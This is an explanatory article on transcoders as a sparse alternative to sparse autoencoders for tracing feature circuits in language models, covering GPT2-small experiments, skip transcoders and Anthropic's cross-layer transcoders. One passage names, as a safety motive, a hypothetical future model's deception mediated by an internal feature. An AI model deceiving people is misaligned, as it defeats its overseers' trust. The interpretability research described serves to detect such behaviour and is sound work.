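# Transcoders and the limits of sparse autoencoders in circuit analysis

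## Why can sparse autoencoders not show how an MLP layer computes?

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda argued that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can list what a layer of a language model outputs, but cannot describe how an MLP layer produces its output across all inputs. SAEs are the standard tool in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a trained network arrives at its outputs. The three researchers developed a method for tracing a model's computations with transcoders, which are neural networks trained to imitate one layer in a form that people can read more easily than the layer itself. They posted the method on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI alignment research, on 30 April 2024 as *Transcoders enable fine-grained interpretable circuit analysis for language models*. A fuller paper, *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), followed in June and appeared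 at the NeurIPS conference that year.

### Layers, neurons and features

Most current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turn each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. This vector is the initial value of the residual stream, a vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds its output to. Attention layers alternate with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. Attention layers carry information from one position to another, for instance from a name to a pronoun later in the sentence. MLP layers process each position separately.

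An MLP layer multiplies the incoming vector by a weight matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to get the vector it adds to the stream. The outputs of the nonlinear function are the activations of the layer's neurons. GPT2-small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much interpretability research, has 3,072 neurons in each of its 12 MLP layers. The simplest common nonlinearity, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Without a nonlinearity, the two matrices could be combined into one, which would show how strongly each input direction affects each output direction.

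Most neurons in language models are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to many unrelated things, which makes it hard to understand an MLP layer by reading it neuron by neuron. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) tested 100 neurons from a small conventional model trained on children's stories. They had GPT-4o-mini describe each neuron from the passages that activated it most, then use the description to guess which of 20 further passages would activate it. The guesses were right 60.5% of the time, where chance gives 50%. Neuron-level analysis can still work in some settings. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) cites recent work in which raw neurons sometimes gave explanations as compact and accurate as those built from learned units.

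The superposition hypothesis is the usual explanation for polysemanticity. According to this hypothesis, a model represents far more concepts than it has neurons. Each concept has a direction in the model's vector space, and the directions overlap, which does little harm as long as few concepts are present at any one token. Interpretability researchers therefore look for features, which are learned units that each have an activation and a direction and ideally represent one concept. A circuit is a small set of connected units that together produce some behaviour. To find a circuit, researchers need attributions, which measure how much an earlier unit contributes to a later one.

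Early circuit work used whole attention heads and MLP layers as its units. Dunefsky considered this too coarse, because a model has few such components and each takes part in many different computations. Circuits made of features would be more useful. If a feature seemed to cause gender bias, for example, its connections to earlier and later features would help researchers predict the side effects of removing it.

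### What a sparse autoencoder learns

An SAE is a network with one wide hidden layer, trained to reproduce its own input. The input $x$ is a vector from a single point in the model, such as the residual stream or the output of an MLP layer. An encoder turns it into feature activations, and a decoder turns these back into an approximation of $x$:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

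Each entry of $z$ belongs to one feature. The matching row of $W_{enc}$, the feature's encoder vector, determines which inputs activate it. The matching column of $W_{dec}$, its decoder vector, is the direction that the feature contributes to the reconstruction. Training minimises the loss

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda_1 \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which is the sum of all feature activations times a constant $\lambda_1$ that the researcher chooses. The hidden layer has many more features than $x$ has dimensions, so without the penalty the network could copy $x$ by using many features at once, and those features might not mean anything. The penalty pushes the network towards using only a few features per token.

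Researchers measure sparsity by L0, the average number of features active on a token. An SAE with 20,000 features and an L0 of 50 describes each vector as a weighted sum of about 50 feature directions. Gradient-based training can't penalise L0 directly, because a count changes in whole-number jumps and provides no useful gradient. Raising the penalty coefficient $\lambda_1$ lowers L0 and usually worsens the reconstruction. Some newer SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the $K$ largest activations on each token.

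### Why a connection between two features holds for one prompt only

This loss does not depend on how the model produced $x$. Dunefsky and colleagues argued that training one SAE on an MLP layer's input and another on its output, then looking for connections between the two sets of features, does not solve this problem because of the neurons in between.

An output feature responds to the layer's output, which is a sum over all the layer's neurons. Few features depend on only a handful of these neurons. Excluding features that almost never fired, about 92% of an SAE's features in a one-layer model with 2,048 MLP neurons were dense by a rough test. The test counted a feature as dense if the ten neurons with the largest weights accounted for less than 35% of its squared weights. Only about 4% of features depended mainly on a single neuron.

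The difficulty is easiest to see written out. Leave aside bias terms and normalisation. Neuron $j$ reads the residual stream $x$ through its input weights $w_j$, applies the nonlinearity $\sigma$, and writes along the direction $v_j$. An output feature with encoder vector $e'$ then has the activation

$$z' = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_j (e' \cdot v_j)\;\sigma(w_j \cdot x)\Big)$$

with one term for every neuron. An analyst who wants an exact account of what drives $z'$ has to keep thousands of terms, each with its own nonlinearity. Such a circuit is too large to read.

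The alternative is to settle for a single number per prompt, and there are two common ways to get one. Patching is a causal test: run the model, replace the earlier feature's activation with another value, and see how the later feature changes. Input-times-gradient is a cheaper estimate from calculus. If $z$ now stands for the activation of one input feature, its attribution to $z'$ is

$$z \cdot \frac{dz'}{dz}$$

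that is, how active the earlier feature is, times how sensitive the later one is to it. For an input feature with decoder vector $d$, and as long as the output feature is active, the sensitivity is

$$\frac{dz'}{dz} = \sum_j (e' \cdot v_j)\,(w_j \cdot d)\;\sigma'(w_j \cdot x)$$

The first two factors in each term come from weights and are the same for every prompt. The third, the slope of neuron $j$ at its current input, depends on the whole vector $x$, and so on every other feature present at that position. The attribution is therefore the product of a connection strength and an activation $z$ that both change from prompt to prompt. If the slope were constant, only $z$ would change, and an analyst could study the connection once for all prompts.

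In an invented example, a single neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$, where $a$ and $b$ are the activations of two earlier features. On one prompt, $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0$. The sum is −0.2, so the neuron outputs zero and a small change in $a$ makes no difference. The attribution to $a$ is therefore 0.8 × 0 = 0. On another prompt, $a$ is still 0.8 but $b = 0.5$. The sum is now 0.3, so the neuron is active with slope 1 and the attribution to $a$ is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. The attribution to $a$ changed because $b$ did, although $a$ and the weights stayed the same.

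Patching runs into the same dependence. Setting $a$ to zero leaves the output at zero on the first prompt and lowers it from 0.3 to 0 on the second. (The gradient estimate of 0.8 is larger than that drop because it takes no account of the point at which the neuron switches off.)

Suppose, as in the paper's example, that a test on one prompt shows that an earlier feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature. This is true for that prompt, but it doesn't show that the later feature responds to Polish surnames in general. The surname may have had its effect only because of something else in the text, just as $a$ needed $b$. Similarly, if the test finds no effect on one prompt, the earlier feature may still activate the later one on other prompts.

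Averaging over many prompts does not solve this problem. In the invented example, the average attribution is 0.4, which is wrong for both prompts. A connection that is strong on a tenth of prompts and absent on the rest can have the same average as one that is weak on all of them, and the average changes with the choice of prompts. Dunefsky and colleagues wanted an input-invariant description, one that depends only on the weights, partly for safety reasons. If researchers found a feature that seemed to mediate deception in a future model, they would want to know whether it accounted for all of the model's deception, and testing a sample of prompts could not tell them.

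### How much the connections vary in practice

The algebra shows that connections can change with the input, but how much they change in real models has to be measured. The same group had already encountered such changes in a two-week sprint before the transcoder project, when they tried to use SAEs alone by linearising the MLP layer. They took the derivative of an SAE feature with respect to the layer's input on one prompt and treated the result as the direction in the residual stream that the feature responds to. They could then trace the feature back to individual tokens.

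The method had some successes in one- and two-layer models. One feature appeared to fire only on an opening bracket followed by a quotation mark. The linearised version predicted that an unrelated Hindi character would also activate it, and the group confirmed this by testing the character.

The researchers also measured how stable these directions were. For one feature in the two-layer model, they computed the direction on 48 examples, from weakly to strongly activating, and compared the results by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The average similarity was 0.70 among the 24 strongest examples, 0.31 among the 24 weakest, and 0.11 between the two groups. So the connections were fairly steady where the feature fired strongly, but they were a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere. In another case, the linearised account gave attention almost no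 role in a feature that fires on the ending of words like "doesn't", yet swapping in the attention output from a different prompt changed the feature's activation by more than 1.

Other results suggest that the problem is milder for many features. *Finding Sparse Linear Connections between Features in LLMs* describes an attempt to learn the links between SAE features before and after an MLP layer in Pythia-70M, a small open model. A large fraction of the features could be modelled as if the layer computed them linearly, so a fixed connection strength is a reasonable summary for those features. But an analyst can't identify them from an SAE alone. The 2024 argument is therefore best read as showing that SAEs don't guarantee generality, rather than that every connection is unstable.

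SAEs are still useful for describing what a layer's output contains, and patching their features can give a sound causal explanation of why a model gave a particular answer to a particular prompt. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) likewise say that standard SAEs don't explain the nonlinear steps that produce an activation but are often sufficient for analysing the residual stream. Dunefsky compared SAEs to a debugger, which lets a programmer pause a program and read its variables but doesn't show how a subroutine computed them.

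The features an SAE finds in an MLP layer's output may not match the units that computed it. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on a model they had built with known units. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, of which exactly eight are active at a time. They trained an SAE of the same width and sparsity on one layer's output, then matched each neuron's true output vector to the closest SAE decoder vector. The average cosine similarity was 0.465, compared with 0.709 for a transcoder of the same size, which was also trained on the layer's input. The test suits transcoders unusually well because the layer has the same form as a transcoder, but it shows how much an SAE can miss when it is trained only on outputs.

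### Where the idea of transcoders came from

The linearisation sprint and the transcoder work both grew out of MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors in AI alignment, governance and security. Jacob Dunefsky and Philippe Chlenski were fellows in its fifth cohort, MATS 5.0, in the winter of 2023–24, and continued through the extension, MATS 5.1. Their mentor, Neel Nanda, suggested using transcoders to reverse-engineer features. Dunefsky and Chlenski then trained a sparse stand-in for the whole MLP layer instead of approximating the layer around single prompts.

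The group did not claim to have invented transcoders. In 2023, Max Li, Sam Marks and Aaron Mueller had included a version called "MLP stretchers" among the experimental options in their public code for training SAEs. They thought the results were decent but did not pursue the idea.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (January 2024), a set of informal research notes, contained a closer precedent. Adly Templeton, Joshua Batson, Adam Jermyn and Chris Olah proposed training a sparse model to predict activations at one point in a transformer from those at an earlier point. They were trying this on the nonlinearity inside the MLP layer, on the whole MLP layer, and on an attention layer. The first two variants gave interpretable features, though the team could not yet say whether these were better or worse than an SAE's. They expected this approach to make circuit analysis much easier, because the sparse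 model's input weights connect directly to the outputs of earlier layers and its output weights to the inputs of later ones.

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda credited both proposals, along with a conversation with Batson. They had also picked up the name "transcoder" from others at MATS and did not know who had coined it. They added a worked-out method for tracing circuits with transcoders and the first detailed tests of whether it works.

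## How does a transcoder make the layer traceable, and what did the first tests find?

A transcoder replaces the neurons of an MLP layer with features that each have their own nonlinearity. The connection between two features in different layers then depends almost entirely on weights, so an analyst can study it without choosing a prompt. In the first tests, transcoders matched or beat SAEs on accuracy at the same sparsity. In most of their blind case studies, Dunefsky and colleagues also worked out what a feature responded to from its circuit alone. But GPT2-small's predictions became clearly worse when they replaced all of its MLP layers at once.

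### The architecture and the loss

A transcoder has the same encoder and decoder as an SAE, but its input $x$ is the vector that enters an MLP layer and its output approximates the layer's output:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad TC(x) = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

Training minimises

$$\lVert MLP(x) - TC(x) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda_1 \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The transcoder loss differs from the SAE loss only in its target. A transcoder has to predict the MLP layer's output from its input, which means learning some version of the layer's computation. Training therefore needs activations from both sides of the layer. As of April 2024, Dunefsky and colleagues had identified no other disadvantage compared with SAEs.

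A transcoder resembles a wider MLP layer, with features in place of neurons. The transcoder for GPT2-small's first MLP layer has more than 23,000 features, over seven times the number of neurons, but the L1 penalty keeps nearly all of them at zero on any one token. The group trained a transcoder for each of the model's 12 MLP layers and released them with the code.

### How much one feature contributes to another

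Suppose that a transcoder reproduces its MLP layer exactly. The layer's output is then a sum of decoder vectors, each multiplied by its feature's activation, plus a constant. The residual stream carries this sum forward, because later layers only add to the stream. A feature in a later transcoder takes the dot product of its encoder vector $e'$ with the stream, and this dot product splits into one term for each earlier feature. An earlier feature with activation $z$ and decoder vector $d$ therefore contributes

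$$z\,(d \cdot e')$$

to the later feature at the same token position. The activation $z$ is input-dependent. The dot product $d \cdot e'$ is input-invariant, and anyone can compute it from the transcoders' weights without running the model on any text.

With SAEs, the corresponding formula contained the slope of every neuron in the layer. The transcoder formula has no such slopes, because there is no nonlinearity between the two features. The earlier feature's ReLU comes before $z$, and the later feature's ReLU comes after the dot product. An analyst can also keep tracing backwards, since each transcoder feature has an encoder vector that shows what activates it. An SAE feature on the layer's output has no encoder vector that reads the layer's input.

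Suppose two earlier features, A and B, connect to the same later feature with weights of 0.4 and 0.9. On one prompt, A has an activation of 3 and B has an activation of 0.5. A contributes 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 and B contributes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, so A matters more on this prompt even though B has the stronger connection. On a prompt where B's activation was 3, B would contribute 2.7 with the same weight of 0.9.

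The formula depends on some assumptions:

- The later feature is active. If the total is below zero, the ReLU outputs zero and the contributions have no effect.
- The transcoder is accurate. The attribution describes the transcoder, and it describes the MLP layer only as far as the two agree.
- The normalisation is constant. GPT2-small rescales the stream before each layer by an amount that depends on the whole vector, and the method treats this scale as a fixed number on each prompt.

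The formula also covers only the direct path between two features. An effect that passes through a feature in a layer between them counts as a separate, longer path.

Paths between token positions run through attention heads and need a further assumption. A head computes a score for how much position $t$ should take from each earlier position $s$, then applies a matrix $W_{OV}$ to what it takes. If the analyst holds the score fixed at its value on the prompt, the rest is linear. The contribution of position $s$ to the later feature is

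$$\mathrm{score}(t,s)\,\big((W_{OV}^{\top}e') \cdot x_s\big)$$

where $x_s$ is the vector that the head reads at position $s$. The vector $W_{OV}^{\top}e'$ now plays the part of an encoder vector at that position, and the analyst can look for earlier features that write along it. This shows what information the head moved, but not why it attended to position $s$.

### Reading the weights and searching for paths

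Some of what a feature responds to can be found without running the model on a prompt. A de-embedding is the list of dot products between a feature's encoder vector and the embedding of every token in the vocabulary, and it shows how strongly each token would directly activate the feature. For one feature in layer 0, the first layer of GPT2-small, the top tokens included "kowski", "chenko" and "owsky", which are mostly endings of Polish and other Eastern European surnames.

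De-embeddings are most useful in layer 0, where features tend to respond to single tokens. For a feature in a later layer, the researchers usually looked up its strongest input-invariant connections to layer 0 features, then read those features' de-embeddings.

A strong connection between two features may rarely come into play. Average attribution is the connection weight times the earlier feature's average activation over a dataset, so a strong connection from a feature that rarely fires ranks low. Dunefsky and colleagues compared the two measures on two later features, ranking the earlier features by each. For a layer 5 feature and its layer 0 inputs, the two top-ten lists shared 60% of their members, and the top-50 lists shared 44%. For a layer 8 feature and its layer 2 inputs, they shared 30% and 14%. The group considered the weights a decent guide to which features matter in practice.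 The overlap is far above chance, but in the second case the weights alone would have missed most of the inputs with the highest average attribution.

To explain one activation on one prompt, the group used a greedy search:

1. Compute the attribution of every earlier feature and attention head to the target feature, at every token position, and keep the top $k$. This gives $k$ paths with one step each.
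2. For the earliest unit in each path, find the $k$ units that contribute most to it. This gives $k^2$ longer paths, of which the search keeps the best $k$.
3. Repeat until the paths are as long as desired, then merge them into one graph.

Error nodes in the graph account for transcoder error, bias terms and the paths that the search dropped. Because the search discards weak paths early, it can miss an effect that comes from many small contributions. For one feature, which fires largely on the word "caught", the researchers reported that the search missed some of what the model was doing.

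### Are transcoders as good as SAEs?

A transcoder would be of little use for circuit analysis if it needed far more active features than an SAE or if its features made no sense. Dunefsky and colleagues expected transcoders to do somewhat worse than SAEs, because predicting a layer's output from its input is harder than copying the output. To measure the difference, they trained both with various penalty coefficients on one layer each of GPT2-small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B (the numbers in the Pythia names are parameter counts). They then replaced the layer's output with each network's approximation and recorded the model's next-token prediction loss on 3.2 million tokens of web text.

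At equal L0, the transcoders' loss was equal to or lower than the SAEs' on all three models, and the gap seemed to widen with model size. But the comparison may have favoured transcoders. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* acknowledges that the group tuned the learning rate on transcoders and then used it for both, so better-tuned SAEs might have outperformed them. The test is also not very demanding on GPT2-small, where replacing the layer's output with its average over the whole dataset made the loss only modestly worse. This may be because OpenAI trained the model with dropout, which randomly disables units and so encourages backup circuits.

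Later comparisons found similar results. *DifFRACT* (2026) compares transcoders and SAEs with identical architectures and training setups on FLUX.1 schnell, an image-generation model. At matched L0, transcoders did as well or modestly better in all six settings (the image and text streams at three depths). Korznikov and colleagues found a much larger advantage, with their transcoder's error at the end of training 3.8 times lower than the SAE's, but their model's layers have the same form as a transcoder.

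The 2024 group rated the interpretability of features by hand. They drew 50 random features from a transcoder on layer 15 of Pythia-410M and 50 from an SAE on the same layer's input, then shuffled them. They looked at the passages that activated each feature most, without knowing whether it came from the transcoder or the SAE.

| Rating | Transcoder | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable | 41 | 38 |
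| Possibly interpretable | 8 | 8 |
| Not interpretable | 1 | 4 |

With 50 features each, these differences could easily be due to chance. The SAE and the transcoder differed more in the kind of pattern their features responded to. Among the interpretable features, 16 from the SAE but only 6 from the transcoder seemed to fire on a single token regardless of context. The remaining interpretable features, 22 from the SAE and 35 from the transcoder, depended on context.

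Tracing a circuit through the whole model requires transcoders at many layers, and their errors add up. When the group replaced all 12 MLP layers of GPT2-small, the loss rose from 3.59 to 4.23 nats (units based on natural logarithms). This 0.64 increase means the altered model gave the correct next token about 53% of the probability that the original did, as a geometric average. Keeping the original first and last MLP layers, where the transcoders were least accurate, reduced the loss to 4.06. The group described this as decent fidelity, but a circuit that runs through many of these transcoders may still leave out much of what the original model does.

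### Guessing what a feature does without seeing the text

Researchers usually interpret a feature by reading the passages that activate it most. They may then notice only the parts of a circuit that fit the pattern they saw in those passages. Dunefsky and colleagues therefore ran blind case studies, in which they had to explain a feature without seeing the text of any prompt. They could refer to prompts by number, trace circuits on them, and read any de-embeddings.

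Their main example was feature 355 in the layer 8 transcoder of GPT2-small. They took a prompt on which it fired strongly at token 37 and searched for the paths that led to that activation. At token 37 itself, the strongest contributions came from two layer 0 features whose de-embeddings were semicolons. A layer 6 feature also contributed there, and its strongest connections led back to the same two features.

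Other contributions came from earlier tokens through attention heads. A feature at token 36 had years such as 1973 and 1967 at the top of its de-embedding. A layer 6 feature active at token 35 had its strongest layer 0 connections to features for Eastern European and English surnames. A feature at token 31 represented an opening bracket. The pattern was a bracket, some unknown tokens, a surname, a year and a semicolon, so the researchers guessed that feature 355 fires on semicolons in academic citations. A second prompt gave a similar circuit, with a small contribution from a feature for tokens such as "Retrieved" and "Springer".

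They then read the passages that activated the feature most. These did include semicolons in citations, among them "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)", the prompt they had started from. But the feature also fired more weakly on semicolons in other bracketed phrases. The group had missed this broader behaviour because they had analysed only strong activations, and they thought weaker examples might have revealed it. They therefore still needed to choose prompts well, even with input-invariant weights.

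The paper's main text gives the number of blind studies as nine in one place and eight in another, but a table in its appendix lists nine. The researchers counted five as successes, two as mostly successful and two as failures. In seven of the nine, they weren't allowed to see which layer 0 features were active, because these features often correspond to single tokens and can reveal much of the prompt. Five to seven successes out of nine under these conditions is good evidence that the circuits contain real information about what features respond to, but the sample is small and the researchers judged their own guesses. They also didn't try the same exercise with SAEs, so the studies can't show how much of the success was due to transcoders.

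### The greater-than circuit

The group also tested the method on a behaviour that other researchers had already explained. Given "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", GPT2-small tends to continue with a two-digit number above 37. Hanna and colleagues had traced this to a circuit in which the layer 10 MLP is important, and studied that layer neuron by neuron.

The transcoder search on a single prompt also led to layer 10, where features received their input through one attention head in layer 9. The group then ran all 100 prompts of this form, one for each two-digit ending. The layer 10 features whose activations varied most across the prompts took their input from layer 0 features for two-digit numbers. These numbers also appeared among the strongest connections when the researchers used weights alone, which they had not expected because only 100 of the more than 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary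 are two-digit numbers. Several layer 10 features each responded to a certain range of years and made later years more likely as the next token.

To compare features with neurons, the researchers ranked the top 100 of each by how much their activations varied across the prompts. They kept the top $k$, set the rest of the layer to zero, and measured how much more probability the model gave to valid years than to invalid ones. With fewer than 24 units kept, features did better than neurons. Adding the 24th feature, number 5315, sharply reduced this difference. That feature raised the probability of all years about equally, which does not help distinguish valid years from invalid ones.

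Without feature 5315, a handful of features recovered most of the original model's performance, while it took many more neurons to reach the same level. No number of features recovered all of the performance. Removing a feature after seeing that it hurts the result makes the comparison more favourable to transcoders, and ranking by variance is only one way to choose neurons. Later work, including *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, has found neurons to be more useful than this test suggests.

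### Skip transcoders

The hand ratings of 2024 left it unclear whether transcoder features are easier to interpret than SAE features or just as easy. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) compared the two with automated scoring, which lets researchers test many more features. As in Korznikov and colleagues' GPT-4o-mini test of neurons, the score depends on how well a written description predicts where a feature fires. The team trained transcoders and SAEs on the same models and data, keeping the $K$ largest activations (TopK) instead of using an L1 penalty. The transcoder features scored significantly higher.

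Inserting an ordinary transcoder into Pythia-160M, however, raised the model's loss more than inserting an SAE did. This differs from the 2024 finding that transcoders were at least as accurate as SAEs. The two studies used different models and different ways of enforcing sparsity, either of which could explain the disagreement.

Paulo and colleagues dealt with the higher loss by adding a direct linear route from the transcoder's input to its output:

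$$TC_{skip}(x) = W_{dec}\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}) + W_{skip}\,x + b_{dec}$$

A skip transcoder adds a linear connection from the layer's input to its output. It did better than SAEs on both interpretability and loss. A plausible reason is that part of what an MLP layer does is close to linear. An ordinary transcoder has to use some of its few active features to imitate that part, while the skip connection can handle it with a single matrix, leaving the features for the rest.

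The team did not run any circuit experiments, but the skip connection's effect on circuit analysis follows from the formula. If an earlier feature writes along $d$ and a later one reads along $e'$, the skip connection adds a contribution of $z\,(e' \cdot W_{skip}\,d)$. The weight still doesn't depend on the input, so tracing still works. But $W_{skip}$ is a full matrix with no features of its own, so an analyst can't say which concepts the layer used in the part of the computation that passes through it.

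### What the first work left open

Dunefsky and colleagues were optimistic about transcoders but named several problems they had not solved. A transcoder and an SAE can increase loss by the same amount while making different errors, and the group did not know whether the two fail in the same ways. They also did not know whether either finds the features a model actually uses, or whether a model has one true set of features. Holding attention scores fixed, a standard workaround, also left part of every circuit unexplained.

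All the circuit studies used GPT2-small, and the researchers could not say whether circuits in larger models would stay sparse enough to read.

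## What did Anthropic keep and change in its cross-layer transcoders?

Anthropic's researchers kept the 2024 method of tracing contributions between transcoder features, but they let each feature write to many layers instead of one. In March 2025 they published the new design and used it to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. The resulting circuits were shorter and more complete than those from ordinary transcoders. But each circuit describes a single prompt. The original aim was to find connections that hold for every prompt, and the researchers had only limited success with that.

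In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues chose transcoders over SAEs to get direct connections between features, as Dunefsky and colleagues had in 2024. They called their graph-building logic "essentially the same" as in the 2024 work. They added cross-layer features, a pruning method that considers the whole graph, an interactive interface, and tests that perturb features inside the original model. They also counted error nodes as new, although the 2024 graphs already had a rougher kind.

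### Features that write to many layers

Ordinary transcoders, one for each MLP layer, tend to learn the same feature at multiple layers. One likely cause is that the residual stream grows roughly exponentially from layer to layer in many models. The model rescales the stream before each layer reads it, so information from earlier layers fades unless later layers write it again. Per-layer transcoders then need a near-copy of the feature at each layer that rewrites it, and every copy appears in the circuit.

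Ameisen and colleagues saw this on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". The graph from per-layer transcoders contained a path of length seven with only Copenhagen features. If the transcoder at any of those layers had lacked such a feature, the path would have broken there, and an analyst could not have traced it back to the word "Copenhagen".

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can represent the whole chain with features in the first layer. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the feature activations $z^{\ell}$ and the reconstructed MLP output $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ are

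$$z^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,z^{\ell'}$$

JumpReLU sets numbers below a threshold to zero and leaves larger ones unchanged. In a 10-layer model, a feature that reads at layer 3 has eight decoder vectors, one for each layer from 3 to 10. The encoder works as before, but features from all ten layers now contribute to the output at layer 10.

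All the layers train together, on the loss

$$\sum_{\ell} \lVert \hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_{i} \tanh\big(c\,\lVert W_{dec,i}^{\ell} \rVert\, z_i^{\ell}\big)$$

where $y^{\ell}$ is the true MLP output, $W_{dec,i}^{\ell}$ joins all the decoder vectors of feature $i$ into one, and $\lambda$ and $c$ are constants that the researcher chooses. The tanh function levels off at 1, so a strongly active feature costs about the same however strong it is. This makes the penalty closer to a count of active features than the L1 penalty was. Multiplying by the decoder's length stops the network from lowering the penalty by shrinking activations and lengthening decoder vectors to compensate.

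### How accurate are the replacements?

The largest CLT for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with 88 active on an average token and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with 235 active on an average token, but its error was higher, at 21.7%.

Ameisen and colleagues then replaced all the MLP layers of the 18-layer model with the CLT at once. The most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of test prompts. The figure would probably be higher on ordinary text, because they chose prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, which excludes the easiest predictions. Even so, a replacement that changes the top prediction half the time is a weak basis for explaining what the original model did on a particular prompt.

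Anthropic built a local replacement model for each prompt it studied. It ran the original model, recorded its attention patterns and normalisation scale factors, and held both fixed. It then measured the cross-layer transcoder's error at every layer and token position and added it back as a constant. On that prompt, the local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original. The only remaining nonlinearities are the features' thresholds, so the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier features. Matching the output on one prompt does not guarantee that the two models reach it by the same steps.

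### From millions of connections to a readable graph

An attribution graph shows these contributions. Its nodes are the active features, the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, the error nodes and the most likely next tokens. The 2024 attribution formula gives the value of each edge, except that the connection weight now sums over all the layers the source feature writes to and all the paths through frozen attention heads.

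Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Where the 2024 search discarded weak paths early, Ameisen and colleagues count every path before they prune. They take the size of each edge, ignoring its sign, and scale the edges into each node so that they sum to one. If $A$ is the resulting matrix, $A^2$ gives the strength of all two-step paths, $A^3$ of all three-step paths, and so on. The total influence of each node on every other is

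$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

The researchers prune each graph to the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, which typically leaves one in ten nodes and one in 500 edges. Many pruned graphs still contain hundreds of nodes, so the researchers group similar features by hand. For example, when the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", three separate features respond to the word "Digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter matters here, so the researchers treat the three features as one unit. Grouping makes the final diagrams readable, but it depends on the analyst's judgement.

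### Are cross-layer transcoders worth the cost?

Two example prompts show how much the choice of transcoder can matter. Both comparisons used 10 million features for each kind of transcoder on the 18-layer model. The path lengths come from an analogy about capital cities, and the other scores come from a sentence about patent examiners.

| Measure | Cross-layer | Per-layer |
|---|---|---|
| Average path length | 2.3 | 3.7 |
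| Completeness score | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Replacement score | 0.61 | 0.37 |

Completeness is the share of the inputs to important nodes that comes from features or tokens instead of error nodes. The replacement score is a stricter measure, the share of influence on the output that an analyst can trace back to the prompt's tokens without meeting an error node. Longer paths are more likely to include an error node. If 78% of the inputs at every step were free of error, about 61% of the influence would still be free of error after two steps, but only 37% after four. This would explain why the two kinds of transcoder differ little in completeness but much more in replacement score.

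These numbers come from single graphs, but Ameisen and colleagues also compared average scores over 260 prompts. Switching from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders again improved the scores more than anything else they tried.

CLTs need more decoder weights than per-layer transcoders, by a factor of roughly half the number of layers in the model. The team estimated that training a 2-million-feature CLT on the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, would take about 210 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. A 5-million-feature CLT on the 9-billion-parameter version would take about 3,844 hours. With equal training compute, they found CLTs as good as per-layer transcoders on some measures and better on others.

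A broader test gave a similar but less striking result. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, a group from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind, trained CLTs and per-layer transcoders with roughly equal numbers of parameters on GPT2-small. CLTs generally had higher replacement scores, but per-layer transcoders were "not dramatically worse". The group also tried skip transcoders, which had seemed to offer the same benefit with little extra computation. These had lower reconstruction error than ordinary transcoders but no clear advantage in replacement score on GPT2-small, perhaps because the skip connection also passes on errors from earlier layers. On Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model from Meta, they helped somewhat, though less than CLTs did.

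### Connections that hold for every prompt

A CLT also has input-invariant connections. For a source feature $s$ at layer $\ell_s$ and a target feature $t$ at a later layer $\ell_t$, the weight is the sum of the source's decoder vectors for the layers in between, multiplied by the target's encoder vector:

$$V_{st} = \Big(\sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} d_s^{\ell}\Big) \cdot e_t$$

These weights are hard to interpret because millions of features share one residual stream, so nearly every pair has some connection, including pairs that never fire together. Ameisen and colleagues call these connections interference. When they listed the strongest connections of a feature that prompts the 18-layer model to name a game, many had no clear relation to games.

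Anthropic took 1,000 features and searched about 150 million tokens of text for cases where both features in a connection were active. Even among positive weights above the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion linked features that were never active together in the sample. Some of those pairs might be in a larger sample, but ranking connections by weight alone is a poor guide to which ones the model uses.

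The obvious remedy is to give more weight to pairs that do fire together. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* had already used average attributions for this purpose. Ameisen and colleagues modified the average to favour cases where the target is strongly active, because weak activations often have several unrelated causes. They named the result target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA):

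$$V_{st}^{\mathrm{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[z_t\,z_s]}{\mathbb{E}[z_t]}\,V_{st}$$

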